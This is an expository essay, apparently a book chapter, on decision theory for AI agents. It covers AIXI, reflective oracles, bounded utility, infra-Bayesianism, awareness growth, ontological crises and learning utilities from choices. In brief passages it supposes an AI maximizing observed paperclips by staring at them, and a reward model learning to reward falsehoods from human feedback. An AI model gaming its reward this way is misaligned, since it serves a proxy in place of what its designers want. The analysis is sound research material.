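No computer can run AIXI. Calculating w requires determining which programs will eventually print a given history, and no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that never finishes. Hutter describes AIXI as only limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce estimates that approach the right answer, but with no way to determine how close they are. Since AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, no environment on its list contains AIXI or a competitor's copy of it.

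Limiting the computation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a simpler agent considers only programs below a certain length that finish each step within a million operations. To weigh these programs it has to run all of them, which takes far more than a million operations, so the agent is not among the programs it considers.

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. AIXI's guarantee about prediction doesn't require realizability, since AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor even if the world is not computable. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume it. Without realizability, they warn, an agent's probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be arbitrarily bad, and it may switch between hypotheses forever.

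An agent that follows Bayes' rule can swing forever between false hypotheses if its model leaves out the true one. Suppose an agent observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it does so 40 percent of the time, and begins with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once there have been 20 more heads than tails, the odds are above 3,300 to 1. Heads will eventually lead by 20, then tails will, and so on without end, so the agent keeps becoming almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

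One could add the fair coin to this agent's hypotheses, but an agent that is part of its world faces a more general obstacle. It can't hold a model of the world in every detail, because that model would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are short enough to store, even if the agent could work out only a few of their consequences. But Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hypothesis according to what it predicts, so an agent that can't work out the predictions can't apply the rule. Savage set this difficulty aside by assuming an agent that makes no logical errors.

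### Reflective oracles

Other agents cause a similar problem. For example, two companies' AIs may each try to simulate the other in full and never finish. In game theory, a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the way the other players really behave. It is hard to find a large set of policies for which every player's prior can meet this condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until betrayed, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such beliefs is a policy of the same kind, so both players' priors can contain a grain of truth. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the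 other player's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither considered.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program prints 1 with a probability above p, where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the definition permits either answer.

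Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about that set. Each of the two companies' AIs can then have a correct hypothesis about the other. Like AIXI, the oracle is limit-computable, so a computer can approximate it.

Including the correct hypothesis in an agent's model still doesn't guarantee good choices. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes expected reward in an unknown environment may never learn to act well, because it avoids actions that it wrongly believes will do lasting harm. Agents do better with Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as though it were true. They eventually reach an approximate equilibrium, where none could gain more than a small amount by changing its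 policy. This requires some willingness to take actions that may be irreversible.

The original proof concerned programs that print only 0 and 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it, proving that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for any finite set of symbols. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents whose possible universes contain other agents that use the same universal predictor, and proves that a consistent predictor of this kind exists for every universal prior that a computer can approximate from below. These results show that an agent needn't be more powerful than everything it models. But agents built on reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so the results don't help a finite machine store a complete model of its world.

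### Utility over every computable future

Universal priors give a reason to bound utility that is separate from Savage's postulates. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that expected utility breaks down under three conditions:

- The utility function depends on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
- Every computable environment has a probability above zero, and a program can calculate, from the code of any such environment, a positive number that its probability is sure to equal or exceed.
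- The utility function is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read the beginnings of some histories and return, for each, a whole number that the utility will at least equal however the history continues. These numbers have no upper limit, even among histories that agree with everything the agent has seen so far.

Any computable utility function without an upper limit meets the third condition. When all three conditions hold, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

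The proof relies on the fact that short programs can describe enormous numbers. As the maximum program length increases, the largest number that a halting program can print grows faster than any computable function. De Blanc matches such programs with environments that deliver at least that much utility. Since the probabilities of these environments can't shrink that fast, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the sum does not converge.

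Suppose the company's AI has a utility equal to the balance it will read on an account statement in ten years, and the statement may have any number of digits. Then a careful investment plan and giving all the money away both have an infinite or undefined expected utility, so the AI can't use expected utility to choose between them.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this. A designer could make utility depend on something other than perceptions, choose a utility function that no program can compute, leave out some computable environments, or bound the utility function. The last seems simplest to him. In an earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he showed that computable utility functions under such priors must be bounded to avoid the problem. AIXI avoids it if its rewards come from a fixed range, because it adds up only finitely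 many of them.

Bounding the utility function makes expected utilities finite, but the resulting choices can still be unreasonable. A program of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the bound is 10⁴⁰ units, a far-fetched environment described by a program of that length can still add about eight billion units to the value of a plan. Someone has to choose the bound, and neither Savage's postulates nor de Blanc's theorem determines how high it should be.

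Even a bounded utility function may leave an agent with no best policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the example of an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts. Whichever step it chooses, it would earn more by acting one step later. They exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. They prove that a version of AIXI with any continuous utility function, in place of a sum of rewards, has an optimal policy.

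Wyeth and Hutter mainly discuss how to handle programs that stop. Some programs in the universal prior describe the beginning of a history and then print nothing more, and no method can remove them all. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance, since the program gives no further predictions. For the second reading, they replace the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions that fit what the program did predict, and value a policy by its worst expected utility over that set.

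Treating stopping as death or as ignorance can reverse a decision. In one of their environments, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If stopping is treated as death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If stopping is treated as ignorance, the worst the agent can expect afterwards is 1 per step, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 by their formula, so it beats playing safe.

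When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings agree. Otherwise the engineer has to decide how much the AI should value a history once its model stops describing it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a risk of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst.

### Agents smaller than their world

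Some researchers start from the fact that an agent is smaller than its world. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) summarizes it as the view that the world is so large and complex that designers can't anticipate how an agent's design may need to change. Such an agent may never have room for the best fixed policy, so it should keep learning about the part of the world it is in and give up some of what it knew about other parts.

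*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. Its environment can simulate any computer, and each part of the environment changes according to its immediate neighbors. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of an endless grid black or white. The agent is a finite pattern inside the environment, so its memory is finite while the environment has no limit.

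They also propose interactivity as a measure of how well such an agent adapts. The complexity of a series is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behavior minus the complexity of that behavior given the past. Interactivity is high when the future behavior is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that an agent's size limits its interactivity, and that an agent that maximizes interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

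The experiment has no outside world. A neural network, the policy, repeatedly turns its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, into the next one, and a linear predictor forecasts these actions. The researchers simulate 10 steps ahead with two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning, and train the policy to make the frozen copy's errors as large as possible relative to the other's. Policies with only linear layers sustained this difference and did much better with more layers, up to four. Wider layers helped only a little. Policies with the usual nonlinear layers collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

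Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method effectively multiplies the 4 layers by the 10 steps, and the resulting instability may partly explain the collapse. The experiment also provides little evidence about an AI with a task. Interactivity rewards an agent for continuing to learn and drops to zero as soon as the predictor stops changing, so the theorem that such agents must keep learning is partly a consequence of the chosen goal. An AI that maximizes a company's value has a reason to keep learning only if what it learns improves its decisions.

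*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI cannot avoid the problem by reacting well to each situation without a model of the world. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must observe the current state in full. The probabilities of moving from one state to another must depend only on the current state and the chosen action, and must never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and there must be at least two actions. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

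From such an agent's choices alone, one can calculate the probability P of any move between states with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and see which it tries. For example, the agent might succeed either by making a machine start at least 30 times in 50 attempts or by making the machine start fewer than 30 times. The agent's choice is evidence about how reliable the machine is.

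If n is 51, δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. Making the goals a hundred times as long lowers that limit to about 0.01. But if P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error may be as large as 0.0067, more than six times P. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks and know almost nothing about rare events, including the kind that Binmore calls black swans. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model.

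Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They contrast their theorem with Savage's, which can assign beliefs to any agent with consistent preferences, however wrong those beliefs are. They instead assume that the agent succeeds, without assuming consistent preferences, and infer that it has captured something true about its environment.

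The assumptions describe a closed world, though, and an open-ended AI has to work beyond environments that are finite, fixed and fully visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption of full visibility. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that agents with such guarantees are effectively limited to domains where learning the dynamics is feasible. So the company's AI can't avoid needing a model by reacting without planning, and where it can't learn a good enough model, it has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks.

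### Hypotheses that leave something out

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to drop the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely. Vanessa Kosoy, who objected to Demski's case against utility functions, has developed it with the mathematician Alexander Appel since 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is correct if the set contains the true distribution. The agent can therefore have a correct hypothesis about interest rates that makes no assumptions about the weather. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

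Suppose the company's AI knows only that the probability of strong demand is between 0.3 and 0.6. One contract pays 10 if demand is strong and nothing otherwise, and another always pays 4. The AI judges each contract by its lowest expected value, which is 3 for the first, so it chooses the second. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.45, would value the first contract at 4.5 and choose it instead.

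To learn, the agent has to find out which of its sets is correct. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this problem for an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only what that option yields. Regret is the reward the agent loses while it learns. Kosoy measures it against the best payoff that the correct set guarantees, which may be less than the agent could have earned with full knowledge. She proves upper limits on one algorithm's regret and, in some cases, lower limits that no algorithm can beat.

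Appel and Kosoy prove further bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), including some for multi-step decisions. In one family of hypotheses they discuss, each hypothesis specifies one recommended action for every situation and makes no prediction about the other actions. For the recommended action, it gives only a minimum for the average sum of the reward and a score for the next state. A finite machine could store many such hypotheses, and one of them might well be true of a world far bigger than the machine.

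This work is still some way from an AI that runs a company. Regret bounds measure lost reward. They don't cover computing time, which is the subject of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an experimental advantage in worst-case performance, the standard that the theory itself sets.

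Infra-Bayesianism keeps Savage's utility function but gives up his single probability for every event. An agent that judges policies by their worst case violates P2, so Savage's theorem can't justify its choices. Infra-Bayesianism also needs at least one true hypothesis, meaning a set of probability distributions that contains the right one. The set of all distributions is certain to contain it, but with that set the worst case for almost any business plan is ruin, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A narrower set can guide the choice but may leave out the right distribution. Choosing how broad to make the set is much like choosing a small world, for which Savage had no rule.

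## What happens to a utility function when the AI conceives of new possibilities

An AI whose model leaves out some possibilities will eventually come across one of them. Suppose the company's AI is deciding whether to apply for a license to sell a new product. It has considered that the regulator might approve, delay or refuse the application. Then it reads that a foreign government took over a similar product and ran it as a public service. The AI had not assigned a probability or a utility to such a takeover.

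Decision theorists call it awareness growth when an agent conceives of new states, consequences or acts. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already considers. A model can grow in three ways, and each affects the old utility function differently.

| Change | Example | What the old utility function still determines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
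| Finer states | Approval may come before or after a competitor's launch | The utility of approval, if the timing makes no difference to its value | How the probability of approval divides between the two cases |
| New states | A court may abolish the license requirement, which has the same result as approval | The utility of that result | How probable the ruling is, and what each act would lead to after it |
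| New consequences | The government takes over the product | How approval, delay and refusal compare with one another | How good or bad a takeover is |

The "if" in that row matters because distinguishing finer states can split one consequence into two. The purchasing agent on the island could treat "heaters" as a single prize only until someone distinguished stormy days from calm ones. Likewise, if approval is worth less after the competitor's launch, approval before the launch and approval after it are separate consequences, and the AI needs a utility for each.

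### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from the economists Karni and Vierø, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). Like Gilboa and colleagues, they treat a state as a list of what each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine, while adding a third act raises it to eight by dividing each old state in two. They illustrate a new consequence with Columbus, who could have considered drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never heard of. Their example of a new act is the nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which were already familiar.

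Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery, and they add conditions that link the two stages. One is that the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. Another applies when the agent discovers new consequences. If two acts yield the same thing in every new state, the agent ranks them by what they yield in the old states, as it did before. It follows that the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence (given the same zero and unit), and that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same. Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism because it adds states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, whereas Bayes' rule removes states and scales up the rest in proportion.

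Suppose the AI gave approval a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 1, delay a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0.4, and refusal a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 0. Applying then had an expected utility of 0.64. Not applying is worth 0.5 for certain, so the AI was going to apply. Now it conceives of a takeover and gives it a probability of 0.2. The old probabilities shrink to 0.48, 0.08 and 0.24, which are still in the ratio 6 to 1 to 3. If u is the utility of a takeover, applying is now worth

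0.48 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.2u = 0.512 + 0.2u.

This is above 0.5 only if u is above −0.06. The AI should therefore apply if a takeover is exactly as bad as a refusal, but not if it is a little worse. The decision depends on u and the 0.2 figure, and the theory doesn't determine either.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap for probabilities and reply that Savage's theory has the same gap. One can derive the probability of a takeover from preferences over the enlarged set of acts, just as Savage derived a prior from preferences. The same reply would apply to the utility function u. The reply is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it doesn't help the engineer, whose AI has no preferences about takeovers yet.

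The rule does preserve some of the AI's earlier rankings. If the AI was choosing between two law firms, and a takeover would leave it equally well off with either, its old ranking of the firms stands. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) proposes an extra assumption that narrows the new probabilities further.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) describes his 1955 objection that anyone who adds a sixth hypothesis to a list of five has to lower the probabilities of the first five, so probabilities over an incomplete list were never secure. Shackle doubted that probability theory was enough for decisions made with such a list.

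### Which ratios to keep

Richard Bradley has defended a general version of the rule, and Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against it with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between the two probabilities must stay the same, the two statements remain equally probable, which leaves a probability of zero that the other tenant is singing.

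Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, study how far the principle of changing one's beliefs as little as possible extends to new propositions. Mahtani considers a restriction they propose, under which two propositions must keep the ratio of their probabilities only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between them. It is irrelevant if it rules out both propositions, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. Here, the landlord and Bob must stay equally probable, but the probability that a tenant is singing can rise. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and the probability that a tenant is singing becomes 0.6, which seems right.

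Mahtani's second story has the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge rules out both heads and the lion, so these two must stay equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4. A bet that pays 10 units on heads would then drop in value from 5 to 4 just because you learned of another design for the tails side. Mahtani acknowledges that Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restriction for such cases, but she argues that no plausible restriction would work. In her view, one must consider the attitudes the agent was already disposed to have toward propositions it had never considered.

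The company's AI faces this choice with a takeover, which it could count as a fourth result or as a form of refusal. The calculation above counted it as a fourth result. If it is a form of refusal, approval and delay keep their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the 0.3 for refusal divides into 0.2 for a takeover and 0.1 for an ordinary refusal. Applying is then worth 0.64 + 0.2u, which is better than not applying as long as u is above −0.7, instead of above −0.06 as before. So if a takeover has a utility of −0.5, the AI should apply if it counts a takeover as a form of refusal, but not if it counts it as a fourth result.

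Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by separating two stages. The agent first revises its list of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the new list. He argues that her stories show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. This reply saves the rule by moving much of the difficulty to the first stage.

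### Savage's theorem for a series of small worlds

Reverse Bayesianism leaves old utilities unchanged. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, shows that they too may have to change. His agent has different sets of states and consequences in each context, such as a moment in time or a way of presenting the problem. Both sets can be incomplete or too coarse. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may fail to think of a tsunami, or may think of one without considering which direction it would come from.

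Dietrich adapts Savage's first six postulates to this setting. He assumes finitely many consequences, so he doesn't need P7. Some of the postulates apply within each context, such as the requirement of a complete ranking of acts, and others connect contexts. His version of the sure-thing principle implies, for instance, that if two acts have the same result whenever it doesn't rain, the choice between them can't depend on how many kinds of dry weather the agent distinguishes. His version of P6 requires only that the agent could always make its states finer, for example by adding the results of some coin tosses, without changing its other preferences. The agent no longer needs infinitely many states at once.

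An agent satisfies these six axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility in every context and three rules hold between contexts:

- On the consequences that two contexts share, the new utilities equal aU + b, where U is the old utility and a is positive.
- On the events that two contexts share, the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context.

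With only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's. It therefore gives a precise sense in which an agent can move rationally from one small world to the next without ever having a complete description of the world.

The rule about utilities is weak when two contexts share only two consequences, since it requires only that the better one stay better. With three shared consequences, it also fixes where the middle utility lies relative to the other two. For example, utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 for bankruptcy, stagnation and profit may become 10, 14 and 20, but not 10, 18 and 20.

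Dietrich's rule compares contexts in pairs, so the utilities in a series of small worlds may not combine into a single utility function. Suppose an AI manages deliveries, staffing and repairs, each of which can go badly or well, and considers two of them at a time. It values improvements in deliveries and staffing equally when it compares those two, and improvements in staffing and repairs equally when it compares those. But when it compares repairs with deliveries, it values an improvement in repairs twice as much. Any two of these small worlds share only two consequences, a bad and a good result in one department, so the AI obeys the rule. Yet no single utility function over all six consequences could produce these choices.

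Such conflicts can't happen in Savage's construction, because the utility of a prize is its expected value in the grand world, whichever small world it appears in. Dietrich doesn't assume that the agent has grand-world utilities, and his axioms allow these conflicts. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion about learning. Bayesian methods can work with whatever incomplete information an agent has, but a learning rule that is sound within those limits may not be rational in a larger setting.

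If no earlier context contained a consequence, Dietrich's theorem implies only that the agent will have some utility for it. The AI could value a government takeover above approval or far below refusal, and all six axioms would still hold. The same is true when an old consequence is split into more specific ones. If refusal becomes "refusal over safety" and "refusal over price", neither was on the old list, so the first rule doesn't apply to them.

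Dietrich also discusses a stronger condition, which would make the utility of a broad consequence the average of its parts' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If refusal had a utility of 0 and its two forms are equally probable, their utilities would have to average 0, but they could be 0.1 and −0.1, or 5 and −5. The condition also assumes that the AI valued refusal correctly before it knew what forms it could take. Dietrich finds it hard to imagine how an agent with limited awareness could do that, and his axioms don't require it. They even allow an agent to value a broad consequence more highly than any of its parts.

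One background assumption makes the theorem harder to apply to an open-ended AI. Dietrich assumes that any set of consequences the agent ever considers could occur together with any set of states it ever considers. He notes that this excludes someone who thinks of being popular only when thinking of winning the lottery. An AI that learns about takeovers by learning about the laws that permit them would start considering the consequence and the states together, and may never consider one without the other.

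### Binmore's upper and lower bounds

The bank that barely considered a nationwide fall in house prices had little basis for any exact probability afterwards. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2016) proposes that an agent in this position should put bounds on the probability of a new event rather than invent an exact figure. He reasons that immediately after a surprise, the agent has only the probabilities it gave to events in its old small world to guide it, so it keeps those and derives the bounds from them. The lower bound is the probability of the largest old event contained in the new event, and the upper bound is the probability of the smallest old event that contains the new event.

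Binmore illustrates this with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. The agent assigns probabilities only to "red" (1/3), "not red" (2/3), the impossible event (0) and the certain event (1). The only one of these events that lies within "white" is the impossible event, so the lower bound on the probability of "white" is 0. The smallest one that contains "white" is "not red", so the upper bound is 2/3.

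The agent values a bet by averaging the two bounds. The average can be arithmetic (a weighted sum) or geometric (a weighted product, or the square root of the bounds' product if the weights are equal). The table shows the value of a bet with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

| Bet on | Lower bound | Upper bound | Arithmetic, equal weights | Arithmetic, weight of 3/4 on the lower bound | Geometric |
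|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| White | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Black or white | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The arithmetic version follows a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, which he thought lay outside Savage's theory. A larger weight on the lower bound reproduces the common preference for betting on red. But Binmore argued in 2016 that unequal weights are irrational under Hurwicz's rule. In his 2017 paper, he finds the geometric average more attractive because it builds in an aversion to unknown odds and still lets the agent update the bounds by Bayes' rule.

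Both versions have awkward results. Under the geometric average, a bet on white is worth no more than a bet that can't win, because multiplying by a lower bound of zero gives zero. Right after a surprise, many new events will have a lower bound of zero. Equal weights lead to a different problem if the 20 balls might be black, white or green. Each of these colors has bounds of 0 and 2/3, so a bet on each is worth 1/3. An agent that bought all three bets at that price would pay 1 for a package that returns at most 1, and nothing if the ball is red.

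In *Ambiguity and awareness*, an agent with limited awareness has several priors, and the set generally shrinks as its awareness grows, until full awareness leaves only one. Binmore's agent goes the other way, starting with exact probabilities that become less exact when it discovers new events. His version seems closer to what happened to the bank. But his bounds apply only to the probabilities of events, so the company's AI would still need a utility for a takeover.

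### Translating a utility function into a new model

Economists usually assume that the agent will have some attitude to whatever it discovers. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a designer who writes a utility function by hand can't assume this. He defines an agent's ontology as the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the AI replaces that model with a better one, its utility function may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

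De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and is meant to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. AIXI avoids this problem because it values only its rewards, and the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because a designer cares about the room, and the reward signal is only a proxy for it.

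His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. To translate a utility function, he looks for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a state in the new model is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

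The method chooses φ together with a second map from the old model to the new one. Suppose we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

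He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points, and the best map it found was the following:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
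|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and the other squares get 0, as one would hope. The map also works for other goals. If the old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would get about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It becomes impractical for large models, and it assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations don't change. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The program also found several local optima, so the result can depend on where the search begins.

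The method has two further limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. Every new utility is an average of old ones, so the AI can't rate anything it discovers above the best state in its old model or below the worst. If a government takeover would be worse than anything in the old model, no choice of φ can express that. The method also matches states by how they behave, without regard to why they mattered. Suppose the old model distinguishes whether a distant stranger is well or ill, but neither condition ever changes or affects anything the agent observes. Swapping the two labels wouldn't change any prediction, so the method can't tell which state of the new model is the one where the stranger is well. A designer who cared about the stranger would have to identify that state some other way.

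De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, which might help in building agents that serve human values. Demski's proposal would also help, because an AI that values the proposition "the room is at 20 degrees" can keep valuing it when its model of physics changes, though it still has to work out which quantum states make the proposition true. Kosoy's objection about language is especially serious here, since a change of model may also change what the words refer to.

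## Utility functions written or learned in one setting and used in a wider one

De Blanc's translation method starts from a utility function that already suits the AI's old model. That function was also produced within a small world, because a designer wrote it with a limited number of cases in mind or a program learned it from a limited number of choices. The AI may then apply it to situations that those cases or choices did not cover.

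A post from Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues that designers can't avoid this by writing a function that covers everything. Its example is an AI meant to maximize the number of paperclips. If utility depends on what the AI observes, the AI will spend its time staring at paperclips, because looking away lowers its utility. If utility depends on the AI's internal description of the world, the designer has to know in advance how a future machine will represent a paperclip. The post concludes, with the caveat that it has no proof, that an AI with a complex goal will have to learn its utility function from examples.

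### Beliefs hidden in choices

Suppose the company wants its AI to learn from a manager's past decisions. Before each launch she could pay for an inspection that would prevent a recall, and she paid whenever the inspection cost less than 2 units of utility. Let p be the probability she gave to a recall without the inspection, and d the difference in utility between no recall and a recall. The inspection was worth pd to her, so pd = 2. The AI can learn this product from her decisions, but it can't learn p and d separately.

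The company's records show that customers return one uninspected product in a hundred. An engineer assumes that the manager knew this and concludes that d is 200, but she thought the figure was one in ten, so d is 20. An AI that uses 0.01 and 200 will reproduce all her decisions about inspections, and no test on those decisions can expose the mistake. If a product later has a fault that will certainly cause a recall unless the company spends 50 units on a redesign, the AI will pay for the redesign because it values avoiding a recall at 200. The manager, who values it at 20, would not.

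With the right value of d, the AI would stop imitating her. If p is 0.01 and d is 20, it would pay at most 0.2 for an inspection, although she paid up to 2. If the records are accurate, the AI would then serve her better than a perfect copy of her would, but an engineer who only compared their choices would think it was malfunctioning.

In general, the preference between two acts f and g depends on the sum of P(s)[u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] over all states s. Choices therefore constrain products of a probability and a utility difference, and a wrong assumption about one factor causes an error in the other. Smith's bets on his wife's operation have the same ambiguity, but here the engineer wants to learn the utilities rather than the beliefs. The engineer can separate the two by using a chance event whose probability everyone accepts. If the manager would give up 10 units to remove a 50 percent chance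 of a recall decided by a spinner, then d is 20. The engineer could also ask her what she believes. Neither method covers consequences that nobody has considered, because somebody has to think of the question.

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. A rater who values truth may choose a false answer because she believes it, and the program then learns to reward the falsehood. Her ratings may also depend on the question's wording. In a survey of only 15 people, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that changing the framing of a question moved the average rating by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The survey tested only two pairs of questions, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair.

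### Reading a reward function as evidence

If a reward function reflects the cases its designer had in mind, the AI could take those cases into account when interpreting it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and assumes that the reward leads to good behavior in the environment the designer had considered. The reward may not be useful evidence about what the designer wants in other environments.

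In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of grass a robot crosses. Let w be the true weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes this reward is proportional to

exp(β w·φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. The calculation is hard because the proportionality constant depends on every reward the designer could have written, and finding out what each of those would make the robot do is a planning problem of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some of these rewards or by pretending that the designer had demonstrated the behavior directly.

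Suppose the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. The lava entry in φ̃ is then zero for every reward the designer could have written, so the written reward carries no information about the true weight on lava, and applying Bayes' rule leaves the robot as unsure about that weight as it was before.

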